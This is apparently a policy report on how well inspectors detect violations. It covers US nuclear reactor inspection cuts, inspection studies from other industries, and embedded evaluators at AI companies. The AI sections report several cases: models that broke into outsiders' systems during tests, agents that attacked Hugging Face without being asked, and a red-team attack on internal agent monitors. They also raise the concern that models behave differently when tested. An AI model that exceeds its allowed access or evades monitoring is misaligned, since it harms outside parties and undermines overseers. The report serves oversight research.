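King scheduled a review of the changes for completion in December 2028, at most two and a half years after they began. The commissioners also ordered a separate review of engineering inspections after 24 months and an assessment of the combined effects of the NRC's regulatory changes. They allowed staff to readjust the programme if safety declined significantly, but did not define a significant decline in their memorandum.

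Crowell had asked staff to name, by the end of 2026, the indicators they would use and examples of results that would count as harm. The commissioners left this request out of their memorandum, although the NRC put performance goals and indicators for oversight on the agenda of a public meeting in July. Choosing the indicators early matters because, with dozens available, some will improve and others worsen by chance. If staff choose after seeing the results, they can find support for concluding either that the cut did harm or that it didn't.

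The review will have limited power to detect harm. At about 50 scrams a year, comparing the two and a half years before the cut with the two and a half years after it would reliably detect only an increase of about 40 percent or more. Precursors would have to more than double for the increase to be reliably detected. Using a longer period before the cut would help somewhat, but it would also bring in more unrelated changes.

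Industry proposals could also reduce the data available. Benney (2026), in *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting*, reported that the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, had recommended dropping two performance indicators, one for scrams with complications and one for the reliability of important safety systems. Both relate more closely to accident risk than ordinary scrams do, so a review of the inspection cuts would be weaker without them.

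The engineering review will also come too early because visits are three years apart, so many plants won't have had the new inspection when staff begin to judge it. Marzano wanted a second assessment in December 2029, after a full three-year cycle, but the commissioners' memorandum did not require one. The commissioners also suspended a planned review of the previous engineering programme, which had started only in 2023, so the NRC replaced that programme before completing a formal test of whether it worked.

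Staff could still use the review to check whether inspectors completed their work, whether plants corrected the problems that no longer become findings, and whether regions applied the new rules in the same way. They could also record how long each violation had existed before someone found it. If inspectors are catching a smaller share of violations at each visit, the average age at discovery should gradually rise. Because the reporting threshold changed, age would be a better measure than the number of findings, though staff would have to compare similar kinds of violations from before and after the change.

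The NRC would have learned more from a staggered cut. It could have cut inspections at a randomly chosen half of the sites in 2026 and kept the rest on the old programme until 2029. Random selection would have made the groups similar on average, and storms, staff losses and new rules would have affected both. Three years would still be far too short to detect a 30 percent rise in scrams, but the NRC could have sent the same independent teams to both groups at the end to count the violations at each site. With 25 sites in each group and an average of 10 violations found per site on the old programme, the teams would have had a good chance of detecting a 30 percent increase if the counts followed a Poisson distribution. Counts at real sites vary more than that, so the teams would probably also have needed to visit the sites before the cut.

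NRC staff considered some less sweeping changes, such as making problem-resolution inspections less frequent only at plants with sustained good performance (*Other Options Considered for the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program Revision*). That would have limited the risk, but it would have made a poor experiment, because those plants' results would tend to worsen through regression to the mean even if the cut did no harm.

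The new three-year schedule gives the NRC another chance to run a fair comparison. It could randomly assign plants to receive the engineering inspection in the first, second or third year. Independent teams could then check for design errors and overdue maintenance at a sample of recently inspected plants and a sample of those still waiting. This would measure the effect of only this type of inspection, not of the whole cut, and the only extra hours needed would be for the independent teams.

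## What stronger studies of inspection in other industries found

Comparing nuclear plants reveals little about what inspection achieves because of reverse causation. In other industries, researchers have found cases where chance or an outside event changed the inspection, such as when inspectors retired, an office closed, or wind kept helicopters away from part of a district. Studies of these cases are fairly convincing evidence that the choice of inspectors affects what gets recorded. They are weaker evidence about effects on accidents, except for common ones such as workplace injuries.

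### New and returning inspectors

Florida's restaurant inspectors arrive unannounced, about every six months on average, and check 55 items. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, analysed 426,831 of these inspections from 2004 to 2010. Inspectors on their first visit to a restaurant recorded an average of 9.4 violations, 27 percent more than the 7.4 that returning inspectors recorded. The number fell when the same inspector came back and jumped when a different inspector took over.

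The fall could mean that restaurants fixed the problems the inspector had found, but repairs can't explain the jump, because they should also have made the restaurants look better to the next inspector.

Florida did not assign inspectors at random, so it might have sent new ones to the dirtiest restaurants. To check this, Jin and Lee used inspector changes that followed departures or hiring in the area, which had little to do with any one restaurant. New inspectors still recorded more violations.

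The raw gap was larger when the previous inspector had visited more often. These are the averages for critical violations, one of the state's three categories:

| Visits by the previous inspector | Recorded if the same inspector returned | Recorded by a new inspector | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1.49 | 1.96 | 32% |
| 4 to 6 | 1.43 | 2.13 | 49% |
| 7 to 9 | 1.48 | 2.25 | 52% |
| 10 or more | 1.49 | 2.20 | 48% |

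Returning inspectors recorded about the same number of violations however long they had been visiting a restaurant, while new inspectors found more if their predecessor had visited for a long time than for a short time. The gap between new and returning inspectors would grow in this way if violations that one inspector overlooks build up until another arrives. But it grew much less once Jin and Lee adjusted for differences between restaurants and inspectors, so most of the growth in the table probably has other causes.

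Jin and Lee considered two explanations for the gap. Restaurants may learn what their usual inspector cares about and neglect the rest, or inspectors may pay less attention once they know a place. To separate the two, they estimated how strict each inspector was from that person's records at every restaurant. After allowing for differences in strictness, they found that a new inspector still recorded 13 to 18 percent more violations than a returning inspector on a second visit. They attributed this remaining gap mainly to new inspectors paying more attention. Bribery was an unlikely cause because only 1.6 percent of inspections led to a fine, and a separate office set the amount.

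The restaurant study measures the benefit of the fresh perspective that Commissioner Wright expected from outside teams. If a returning inspector finds half of all violations, a new one who finds 15 percent more would find 57.5 percent, which is a useful gain but still leaves many undetected. The gain could be smaller at a nuclear plant, or even negative at first, because a newcomer can learn a restaurant's layout in one visit but needs much longer to understand a reactor.

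Jin and Lee also simulated two reforms. Assigning inspectors at random within each district would raise the share of first visits from 27 percent to more than 80 percent and increase the number of recorded violations by 11 to 18 percent. Making every inspector as strict as the strictest would add 12 to 17 times as many violations as random assignment would. That last estimate is a poor guide to policy because the strictest inspector may be recording trivial problems that others sensibly leave out.

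### A better checklist

Florida also offered an unusually good way to separate detection from compliance. Until early 2004, inspectors marked violations on a two-page sheet of 55 broad categories. The state then gave them handheld computers that listed about 1,000 specific violations. Most inspectors in a district switched on the same day, and a restaurant's past record had almost no effect on whether its inspector used the device.

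Jin and Lee (2013), in *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance*, reasoned that restaurants did not expect the device the first time and would have prepared for an ordinary inspection, so any jump in violations at that visit must come from better detection. Recorded violations rose by 11.3 percent. At later visits, they fell by 5.4 percent for each previous inspection with the device, presumably because restaurants began to clean up.

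Suppose inspectors recorded 100 violations before the change. They would record about 111 at the first inspection with the device, 105 at the second and 100 at the third. If inspectors were still detecting 11 percent more of the violations present at the third inspection, the restaurants would have cut their violations by about a tenth, but comparing that inspection with the old ones would show no difference.

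The 5.4 percent figure is an upper limit on the restaurants' improvement, because inspectors may also have searched less carefully once they expected cleaner kitchens. Disease data provide a partial check. In an average 15-day period, a Florida county had a 4.5 percent chance of at least one restaurant-linked outbreak of food poisoning. Jin and Lee estimated that permanent use of the device would lower this by 1.2 percentage points, or about a quarter. That estimate is less certain than the one for detection, because other things affecting outbreaks may have changed over the same years, but it suggests that at least some of the improvement was real.

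When the NRC introduces a new inspection technique, it could use the same method and compare the first results with the last ones under the old technique. The change would have to surprise the plants, but the agency usually discusses new procedures with the industry in advance. Plants knew about the 2026 changes months before they took effect.

### Training and recent practice

Drug factories resemble nuclear plants more closely than restaurants do. The technology is complicated, the rules are broad, and investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have wide latitude in applying them. In *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, Macher, Mayo and Nickerson examined 14,162 inspections of 3,753 plants by 783 investigators between 1990 and 2003. They asked what made an inspection more likely to end in "official action indicated", the most serious of three results.

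About 18 percent of the investigators in the comparison differed significantly from the average, when chance alone would normally produce about 5 percent. The strictest was 44 percentage points more likely than average to call for official action. That figure is probably too high, because the most extreme of many estimates is usually extreme partly by luck. The comparison included only investigators with at least 35 inspections. If 309 identical investigators each did 35 inspections, and one inspection in five led to official action, the one who looked strictest would be about 20 points above average by chance. Luck can therefore explain part of the 44-point difference, but probably not all of it.

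Investigators who had taken a course on sterilisation were about 26 percentage points more likely to call for official action, while those who had taken a course on making active ingredients were about 33 points less likely to. Perhaps the second course taught them to recognise harmless oddities, or perhaps the FDA chose different kinds of investigators for the two courses. Either way, the NRC should not assume that better-trained inspectors will record more problems. After the Diablo Canyon leak, for example, training on corrosion under insulation could help inspectors spot warning signs and dismiss harmless dents.

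Recent practice also mattered. An investigator with 10 inspections in the past year was 20 percentage points more likely to call for official action than one with 5, while inspections from the year before that made no clear difference. In Florida, by contrast, restaurant inspectors who had done no more than 30 inspections recorded 18 to 27 percent more violations than others. This may be because a beginner can follow a restaurant checklist carefully, while judging a drug manufacturing process takes skills that may fade without use.

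Nuclear engineering inspections are more like the drug inspections in this respect. The 2026 cut reduced them the most, which could leave the NRC's specialists with less practice as well as fewer visits.

This evidence is weaker than the restaurant evidence because no outside event determined who inspected which plant. Macher and colleagues adjusted for each plant's products, size and previous result. One version of their analysis also adjusted for differences between the most frequently inspected plants that stayed constant over time. The FDA tried to vary which investigators went to which plants, but it could still have sent its busiest or best-trained people to plants it had begun to worry about.

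Manufacturers and investigators in the study also said that plants avoided improving their production methods because investigators were inconsistent, and a different one might object to the change. A plant that changed nothing could point out that the last investigator had accepted its methods. Nuclear plants could have the same reason to put off a useful modification.

According to Jin and Lee, Feinstein's 1989 study of NRC reactor inspections also found significant differences among inspectors, including some who underperformed. The later studies make that result more credible because they found similar differences in other agencies and with more data.

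### An extra inspector on an oil platform

Federal inspectors fly by helicopter to oil and gas platforms in the Gulf of Mexico at least once a year, alone or in small teams. They can issue a warning or shut down a piece of equipment or the whole platform. Shutting down a large platform can cost more than $900,000 a day. Comparing larger teams with smaller ones would be misleading, because the agency may send more people where it expects trouble.

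Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen (2013, revised 2015), in *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence*, used the weather to avoid this problem. Inspectors choose the day's platforms before they know the flying conditions. If strong wind then closes part of the district, inspectors who had planned to go there join colleagues flying elsewhere. Some platforms therefore get an extra inspector for reasons unrelated to how well they are run. Wind differences on the day before or after an inspection did not predict team size, which is consistent with this explanation.

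Across 2,008 inspections in the Lake Jackson district in Texas, an extra inspector led to about 0.25 more platform shutdowns per inspection, compared with an average of 0.034. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.48, so it is much stronger evidence that an extra inspector increases shutdowns than of how large the increase is. The estimated effects on warnings and equipment shutdowns were also positive, but not statistically significant.

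An extra inspector may notice more or make it easier to resist pressure. Platform staff had reportedly told inspectors things like "there goes my bonus" to discourage them from recording violations.

The offshore result suggests that the NRC's smaller problem-resolution team will record fewer findings. Team size should affect severity less at the NRC, because offshore inspectors choose the penalty on the spot, while NRC inspectors leave the rating of serious findings to others.

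The same study contains an example of reverse causation. Across all the Gulf districts, each extra inspector was associated with 0.016 more incidents, such as fires, spills and injuries, in the following year, about 11 percent of the average. Taken at face value, this would mean that larger teams made platforms more dangerous. In the comparison based on wind, an extra inspector was associated with fewer incidents, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could have been a big reduction, a big increase or nothing. Muehlenbachs and colleagues thought that larger teams probably did deter incidents but that their data were too sparse to show it. They also noted that research on tanker ships had found that compliance inspections did not deter spills.

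### Inspectors who know the operator

An earlier version of the offshore research also studied familiarity. In October 2003 the agency closed its Corpus Christi office and combined that area with Lake Jackson, so platforms there began to see inspectors who knew them less well. Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen (2013), in *The Effect of Inspector Group Size and Familiarity on Enforcement and Deterrence*, compared the change there with the change in the rest of the Gulf, using 21,689 inspections from 2000 to 2006. These are the averages per inspection:

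| | Merged area, before | Merged area, after | Other areas, before | Other areas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector's earlier visits to the platform, past five years | 1.39 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Equipment shutdowns ordered | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Incidents in the next 12 months | 0.041 | 0.062 | 0.044 | 0.105 |

After adjusting for differences between platforms and operators, the study estimated that the merger raised equipment shutdowns by 0.23 per inspection, more than half the average number. It concluded that inspectors who knew a platform were more lenient.

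This result needs some caution because, as the table shows, equipment shutdowns rose by only 0.08 in the merged area, and most of the estimated effect comes from the fall everywhere else. The conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that shutdowns would have fallen just as much in the merged area if the office had stayed open. Similar trends before 2003 support this assumption. But only one area was affected, so anything else that changed there at the same time, such as a stricter supervisor, could have produced the same result.

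The evidence on deterrence is harder to interpret. The main estimates show that incidents rose less after the merger in the affected areas than elsewhere, and the difference is statistically significant. Yet the paper's introduction describes the effect as not significant, and its conclusion reports no evidence that stricter enforcement reduced incidents. The 2015 revision omits the familiarity analysis. Operators also report their own incidents, so stricter inspectors could have made them safer while leading them to report more. The study is reasonable evidence that familiarity affects penalties, but it does not settle whether familiarity affects safety.

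Other research supports the result on penalties. Jin and Lee cite a study of factories in global supply chains by Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), which found that auditors reported more violations at places they had not audited before. In restaurants, the main cause seemed to be fading attention, whereas Muehlenbachs and colleagues emphasised sympathy for the operator and industry pressure. Bringing in a new inspector could help with both fading attention and sympathy. Giving the same inspector a different part of the site to examine could also help with attention, but would do little about sympathy.

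### Random inspections and worker injuries

Choosing at random who gets inspected is the most direct way to learn whether inspection prevents harm. It rules out both reverse causation and a false improvement from regression to the mean. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied California workplaces that received randomly assigned safety inspections and found that the inspections reduced worker injuries with no detectable job loss.

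This study is the best evidence described here that government inspection can make workplaces safer. It doesn't separate the effects of correction and deterrence, and it could understate deterrence if employers who were not inspected also took more care. The finding of "no detectable job loss" doesn't rule out a loss too small for the study to detect.

A study like this is possible because injuries are common. Under the Poisson assumption, a study needs about 1,500 injuries in the group without inspections to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent reduction. A few hundred workplaces could have that many within a few years. If the NRC split the reactors it regulates into two equal groups, each group would have about 25 scrams a year, and the same test would take about 60 years.

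The California study also compared inspection with no inspection in the same period. Every US reactor is already inspected, so the NRC needs to know the effect of reducing inspection hours, not of eliminating them. The first hours may achieve much more than the last, so evidence that some inspection prevents injuries can't show how much inspection a nuclear plant should have.

### How far the results apply to reactors

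The NRC can be fairly confident that its inspectors differ and that changing who inspects a plant would change what gets recorded. Researchers have found such differences in restaurants, drug factories and reactors. The NRC should be much less confident about the size of the effects, because no study here included anyone as familiar with a site as a resident inspector. Offshore, the merger reduced an inspector's average number of earlier visits to a platform from 1.4 to 0.5, and a resident inspector exceeds both figures within the first week at a plant.

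Constant presence also has advantages that these studies could not measure. Almost all the offshore inspections were announced in advance so that a landing pad would be free. The title of Makofske (2025), *Anticipated monitoring, inhibited detection, and diminished deterrence*, suggests that inspections work less well when firms expect them. Nuclear plants can prepare for a scheduled team visit, but not as easily for a resident inspector who may walk in on a Sunday night. A resident can also learn over months what normal operation looks like. That knowledge may be more useful than fresh attention, especially for detecting gradual decline that a visitor would not notice.

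The evidence on outcomes is the hardest to apply to nuclear plants. Food and workplace inspections exist to prevent food poisoning and injuries, which happen often enough to count. The offshore study is closer to the nuclear case, because most of its incidents were far less serious than the disaster that inspectors most want to avoid. It covered only production platforms, which excluded drilling rigs such as the Deepwater Horizon, the source of the huge Gulf spill in 2010. Even a clear fall in minor incidents on those platforms would not have shown that the risk of such a disaster had fallen.

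Random assignment is still practical for questions about detection. The NRC could pick some routine inspection samples at random and have a resident inspector from another plant do them instead of the usual one, much as it already borrows residents for special inspections. Detecting a 15 percent difference in recorded problems would take about 750 problems recorded by the usual inspectors. At the 2011 rate of 846 Green findings a year, a trial covering all the fleet's inspections would take a little under two years. It would take longer under the new reporting threshold, unless inspectors also logged the minor problems they noticed. The visiting inspectors would need time to get to know the plant first, or their unfamiliarity could hide any benefit from fresh attention.

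## What the measurement problems imply for inspectors inside AI companies

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, began letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants US law to require the same of its competitors. When these evaluators report no violations, readers will have to ask, as they do with nuclear plants, whether the company followed its rules or the evaluators missed something. AI companies could test this more easily than the NRC can, because they can plant a fake fault in a computer log and see whether evaluators find it without endangering anyone. It would be much harder to learn whether the evaluators prevent disasters.

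### Proposals and practice in late 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for every leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan regardless of what its competitors did.

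In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed embedded evaluators as one of five principles for US legislation. The others were risk assessments; testing and auditing; a speed limit to keep AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves; and slower development at the most advanced companies.

No US law appears to require AI companies to host inspectors. At the end of November, Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation had largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. Companies have made a looser promise, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to partner with independent auditors or evaluators.

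Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun receiving employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

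The reviews METR published in the following weeks relied mostly on more limited access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report on the risk that its models would act against their developers' intentions. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they weren't confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

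METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took much more work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 1,100 hours, close to the 1,163 hours a year now planned for baseline inspection of a nuclear site. But METR spent the time on a single question, whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These reviews are judgements about risk and speed, so they resemble the NRC's risk analysis more than a resident inspector's search for violations.

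### What a clean report means

If an AI company averages 3 violations in the period an inspection covers, violations follow a Poisson distribution, and evaluators find each one with probability p, then the chance that they find none is e^(−3p).

| Share of violations evaluators find | Chance of a clean report | Average number missed | Chance that a clean report is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55% | 2.4 | 9% |
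| 80% | 9% | 0.6 | 55% |

The last column gives the chance that the company had no violations when evaluators reported none. Weak evaluators are likely to report no violations and are usually wrong when they do, while strong evaluators rarely report none and are right slightly more than half the time when they do.

Usually nobody knows how many violations to expect, and readers want the report to help them judge whether a company is careful. Suppose half of companies are careful and average 0.3 violations, while the other half are careless and average 3. Before any inspection, the chance that a company is careless is 50 percent. A report of no violations lowers that chance to 37 percent if evaluators detect a fifth of violations on average, and to 10 percent if they detect four fifths. Readers who don't know the detection rate can't tell which figure applies.

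More inspections can make up for a low detection rate. Four clean reports in a row from the weak evaluators would lower the chance to 10 percent, the same as one from the strong evaluators. This works only if each inspection has an independent chance of finding every type of violation. If the evaluators never look at a company's internal use of its models, more clean reports won't provide evidence about violations there.

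Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company's search of its own records found few incidents and missed one. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outsiders' computer systems three times during cybersecurity tests, because a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. It had found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did. The search mistakenly left out a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them.

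The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four again is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search that detects only 47 percent of incidents would still find all four about 5 percent of the time. All four also happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so the search might be poor at detecting other types of incident.

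A random sample of the other 472 million transcripts would have to be very large to show that few incidents were missed. If reviewers read 3,000 transcripts and found no incidents, they could be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 contained one, which still allows for about 472,000 missed incidents. To rule out more than 100 with the same confidence, they would have to read about 14 million transcripts and find none.

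### How an AI company could measure detection

Evaluators need a definition of a violation that different people would apply in the same way. They could use "the company used a model internally without the monitoring its policy requires", but not "the company's safeguards were inadequate". The definition also has to specify how to count violations. The NRC recorded three findings from a single mishap at Clinton. Anthropic's four incidents could count as four violations or, because they had a common cause, as one. A company could test its definitions by giving several evaluators the same case files and comparing their answers.

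Once the definitions are in place, the most direct way to measure detection is to plant faults. A small group could insert fake transcripts of a model misusing its access, remove an approval from a copy of the company's records, or switch off monitoring for a harmless test system. Neither the evaluators nor most employees should know which faults are fake. The group would need to keep a secure list of every planted fault so that it could remove them afterwards and nobody would mistake one for a real incident.

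Ten planted faults would be enough to tell very weak evaluators from very good ones. Evaluators who find 20 percent of violations would find five or more of the ten only about 3 percent of the time, while those who find 80 percent would do so more than 99 percent of the time. A precise estimate of the share they find would take more than 30 faults, because finding 15 of 30 still leaves a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. Making the faults realistic is harder than planting enough of them. If the faults are copied from past incidents, the test will measure how well evaluators recognise familiar problems and may overestimate how well they would recognise new ones.

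In a partial precedent, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure AI agents inside the company, and found several new weaknesses. The exercise tested the company's monitoring, not the evaluators, and didn't measure a detection rate. It could measure one if the attacker planned a fixed set of attempts and recorded how many the monitors caught.

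Double inspection would be easier at an AI company than at a nuclear plant, which can't leave a dangerous fault in place for a second team to find. An AI company can copy its logs and records as they stood on a given day, fix any fault immediately, and let the second team examine the copy. The teams would have to avoid sharing notes or using the same AI model to search. If both used Claude to read millions of transcripts, they would tend to miss the same incidents, and comparing their findings would underestimate the total number of incidents.

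Rotating evaluators among companies would help show whether bad findings reflect a strict evaluator or a troubled company. It could also limit the leniency that studies in other industries associate with familiarity. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so evaluators can work at more than one company, but companies will worry that they will carry secrets to a competitor. Random assignment within a company would avoid that problem. Evaluators could draw lots to decide which training projects or internal uses of AI each of them examines, as long as managers don't choose for them.

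Records of inspectors' effort also matter, because a detection rate measured during a thorough inspection doesn't apply to a hurried one. At Diablo Canyon, NRC inspectors spent barely half of the recorded hours near the equipment. An AI company could automatically log which files evaluators opened and for how long. It should also record every request it refused or delayed, because evaluators can't find problems in files they didn't receive, and the evaluators should keep their own copy of that record.

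Finally, the reporting threshold has to stay the same for counts to be comparable over time. At the NRC, a higher threshold can reduce findings without any change at the plants. AI companies also revise their standards often. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists two thresholds that changed since its previous report, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. When a threshold has to change, evaluators could apply the old and new versions to the same cases for a year and publish both counts.

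All of this takes time that a team of six might prefer to spend looking for real problems. Ten planted faults and one double inspection a year would be a reasonable start. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's arrangement that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

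The public mainly wants to know whether evaluators make a catastrophe less likely, so measuring what they detect is only part of the problem. The NRC can't answer that question for nuclear plants even with about 95 reactors and decades of data. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counted only about five companies developing the most advanced models in June 2026. Detecting a 30 percent change in an event's rate takes about 200 events before the change. If the five companies together had 10 serious incidents a year, that would take 20 years of data before the change and another 20 after it, with no comparison group.

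A nuclear plant keeps the same basic design for decades, so a later inspector can find what an earlier one missed, and analysts can use those late discoveries to estimate the share of faults that inspections detect. AI companies replace models within months. A fault in an old model may disappear before anyone looks again, or may pass unnoticed into its successor. Procedures, such as who must approve the internal use of a new model, probably last longer, so evaluators could learn more from checking them repeatedly than from rechecking the models.

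AI also has no close equivalent of a scram, which is frequent, related to safety and hard to hide. Everyone in a control room knows when the reactor shuts down, but Anthropic didn't discover its fourth incident, which happened in January, until August. The number of known incidents therefore depends on how hard companies search, so it is a poor outcome measure for a study of inspection.

Standards are also less settled for AI than for nuclear plants, and inspectors can face more doubt about the facts than a resident inspector usually does on finding a valve in the wrong position. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Even with extensive private data, METR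 could not say whether they had. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of how much progress had sped up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when it included other companies' models.

A nuclear plant can contest a finding but can't delete it from a public inspection report. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, though it removed nothing. For the November assessment, it redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that the information could help other developers move faster. That reason is credible, since five rivals would all like to know how the others train their models, but the redactions leave readers unable to check METR's reasoning.

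Redaction also lowers the share of violations that the public learns about. If evaluators find 80 percent of violations and the company lets them publish half of those, the public learns about 40 percent. METR reduced this problem by securing the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so readers can at least tell when evidence is missing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, went further and backed having Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full version.

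AI models may also behave differently when they recognise that someone is testing them, which a diesel generator cannot do.

### Embedding evaluators before anyone can measure their effect

The best reason to start inspections now is that a confirmed violation can be fixed at once, even if nobody knows what share of violations inspectors detect. A clean report means little without that detection rate. Anthropic found the overlooked transcripts, and through them the fourth incident, while assembling material to share with METR. The company might have found the incident anyway, but the prospect of an outside reader prompted the work that uncovered it.

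Evaluators with access can also notice what a company leaves out. Anthropic's public report in August put the research speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its best estimate was slightly under 2, and it thought the true figure was probably lower still but might be above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. The public statement wasn't false, but nobody outside could have known how close the number was to 2.

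Some dangers arise only inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers have usually examined a finished model shortly before its release, when the company may already have used it internally for a long time. Many risks also depend on procedures that tests of the model can't reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every use of it. Apollo cites an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets nobody had asked them to attack. The behaviour arose well before the final version of the model, so testing that version could not have caught it in time. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument about timing is sound regardless.

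Nobody can measure how much evaluators detect until there are evaluators to test, so waiting for proof that they are effective would also mean waiting forever. Starting early creates the records needed for later comparisons, provided the evaluators log their work from the beginning.

The case against relying on such inspectors is mostly that they have too little power. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026) argues that METR is too small, too close to the industry and entirely dependent on Anthropic's permission. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

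Gyges is right about authority. NRC inspectors have legal powers, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. The worry about independence is reasonable but harder to judge from what has happened so far. Bot Mutiny reported that METR took no payment for the November assessment, and METR published a less comfortable view of the early-warning threshold than Anthropic might have wanted. That is some evidence of independence, though disagreeing about a threshold affects a company much less than asking it to stop a training run.

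A voluntary system also lets companies choose their evaluators, and a company that wants clean reports does best with a team that finds little. While detection rates remain unknown, outsiders can't tell such a team from a strict one at a careful company. Planting faults would reveal the difference, and so would having a government agency assign the evaluators, which should be manageable with so few companies.

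Government evaluators need the power to act. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised a proposed framework in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would have to evaluate models before release. The Center could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model without waiting for the evaluation.

How much these measurement problems matter depends on how people use the reports. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down AI development. To verify such a promise, evaluators have to establish that a company is not secretly moving faster. That depends mainly on clean reports, which are the least informative kind of result when nobody knows how often evaluators detect violations.

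Amodei wrote in his November essay that complying with AI legislation should not by itself protect companies from liability for harm (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Compliance by itself should not earn a company permission to train or release a model either. From the first day, a regulator could act on the problems evaluators find, but it should give little weight to their clean reports until planted faults or a double inspection have shown how much they miss.
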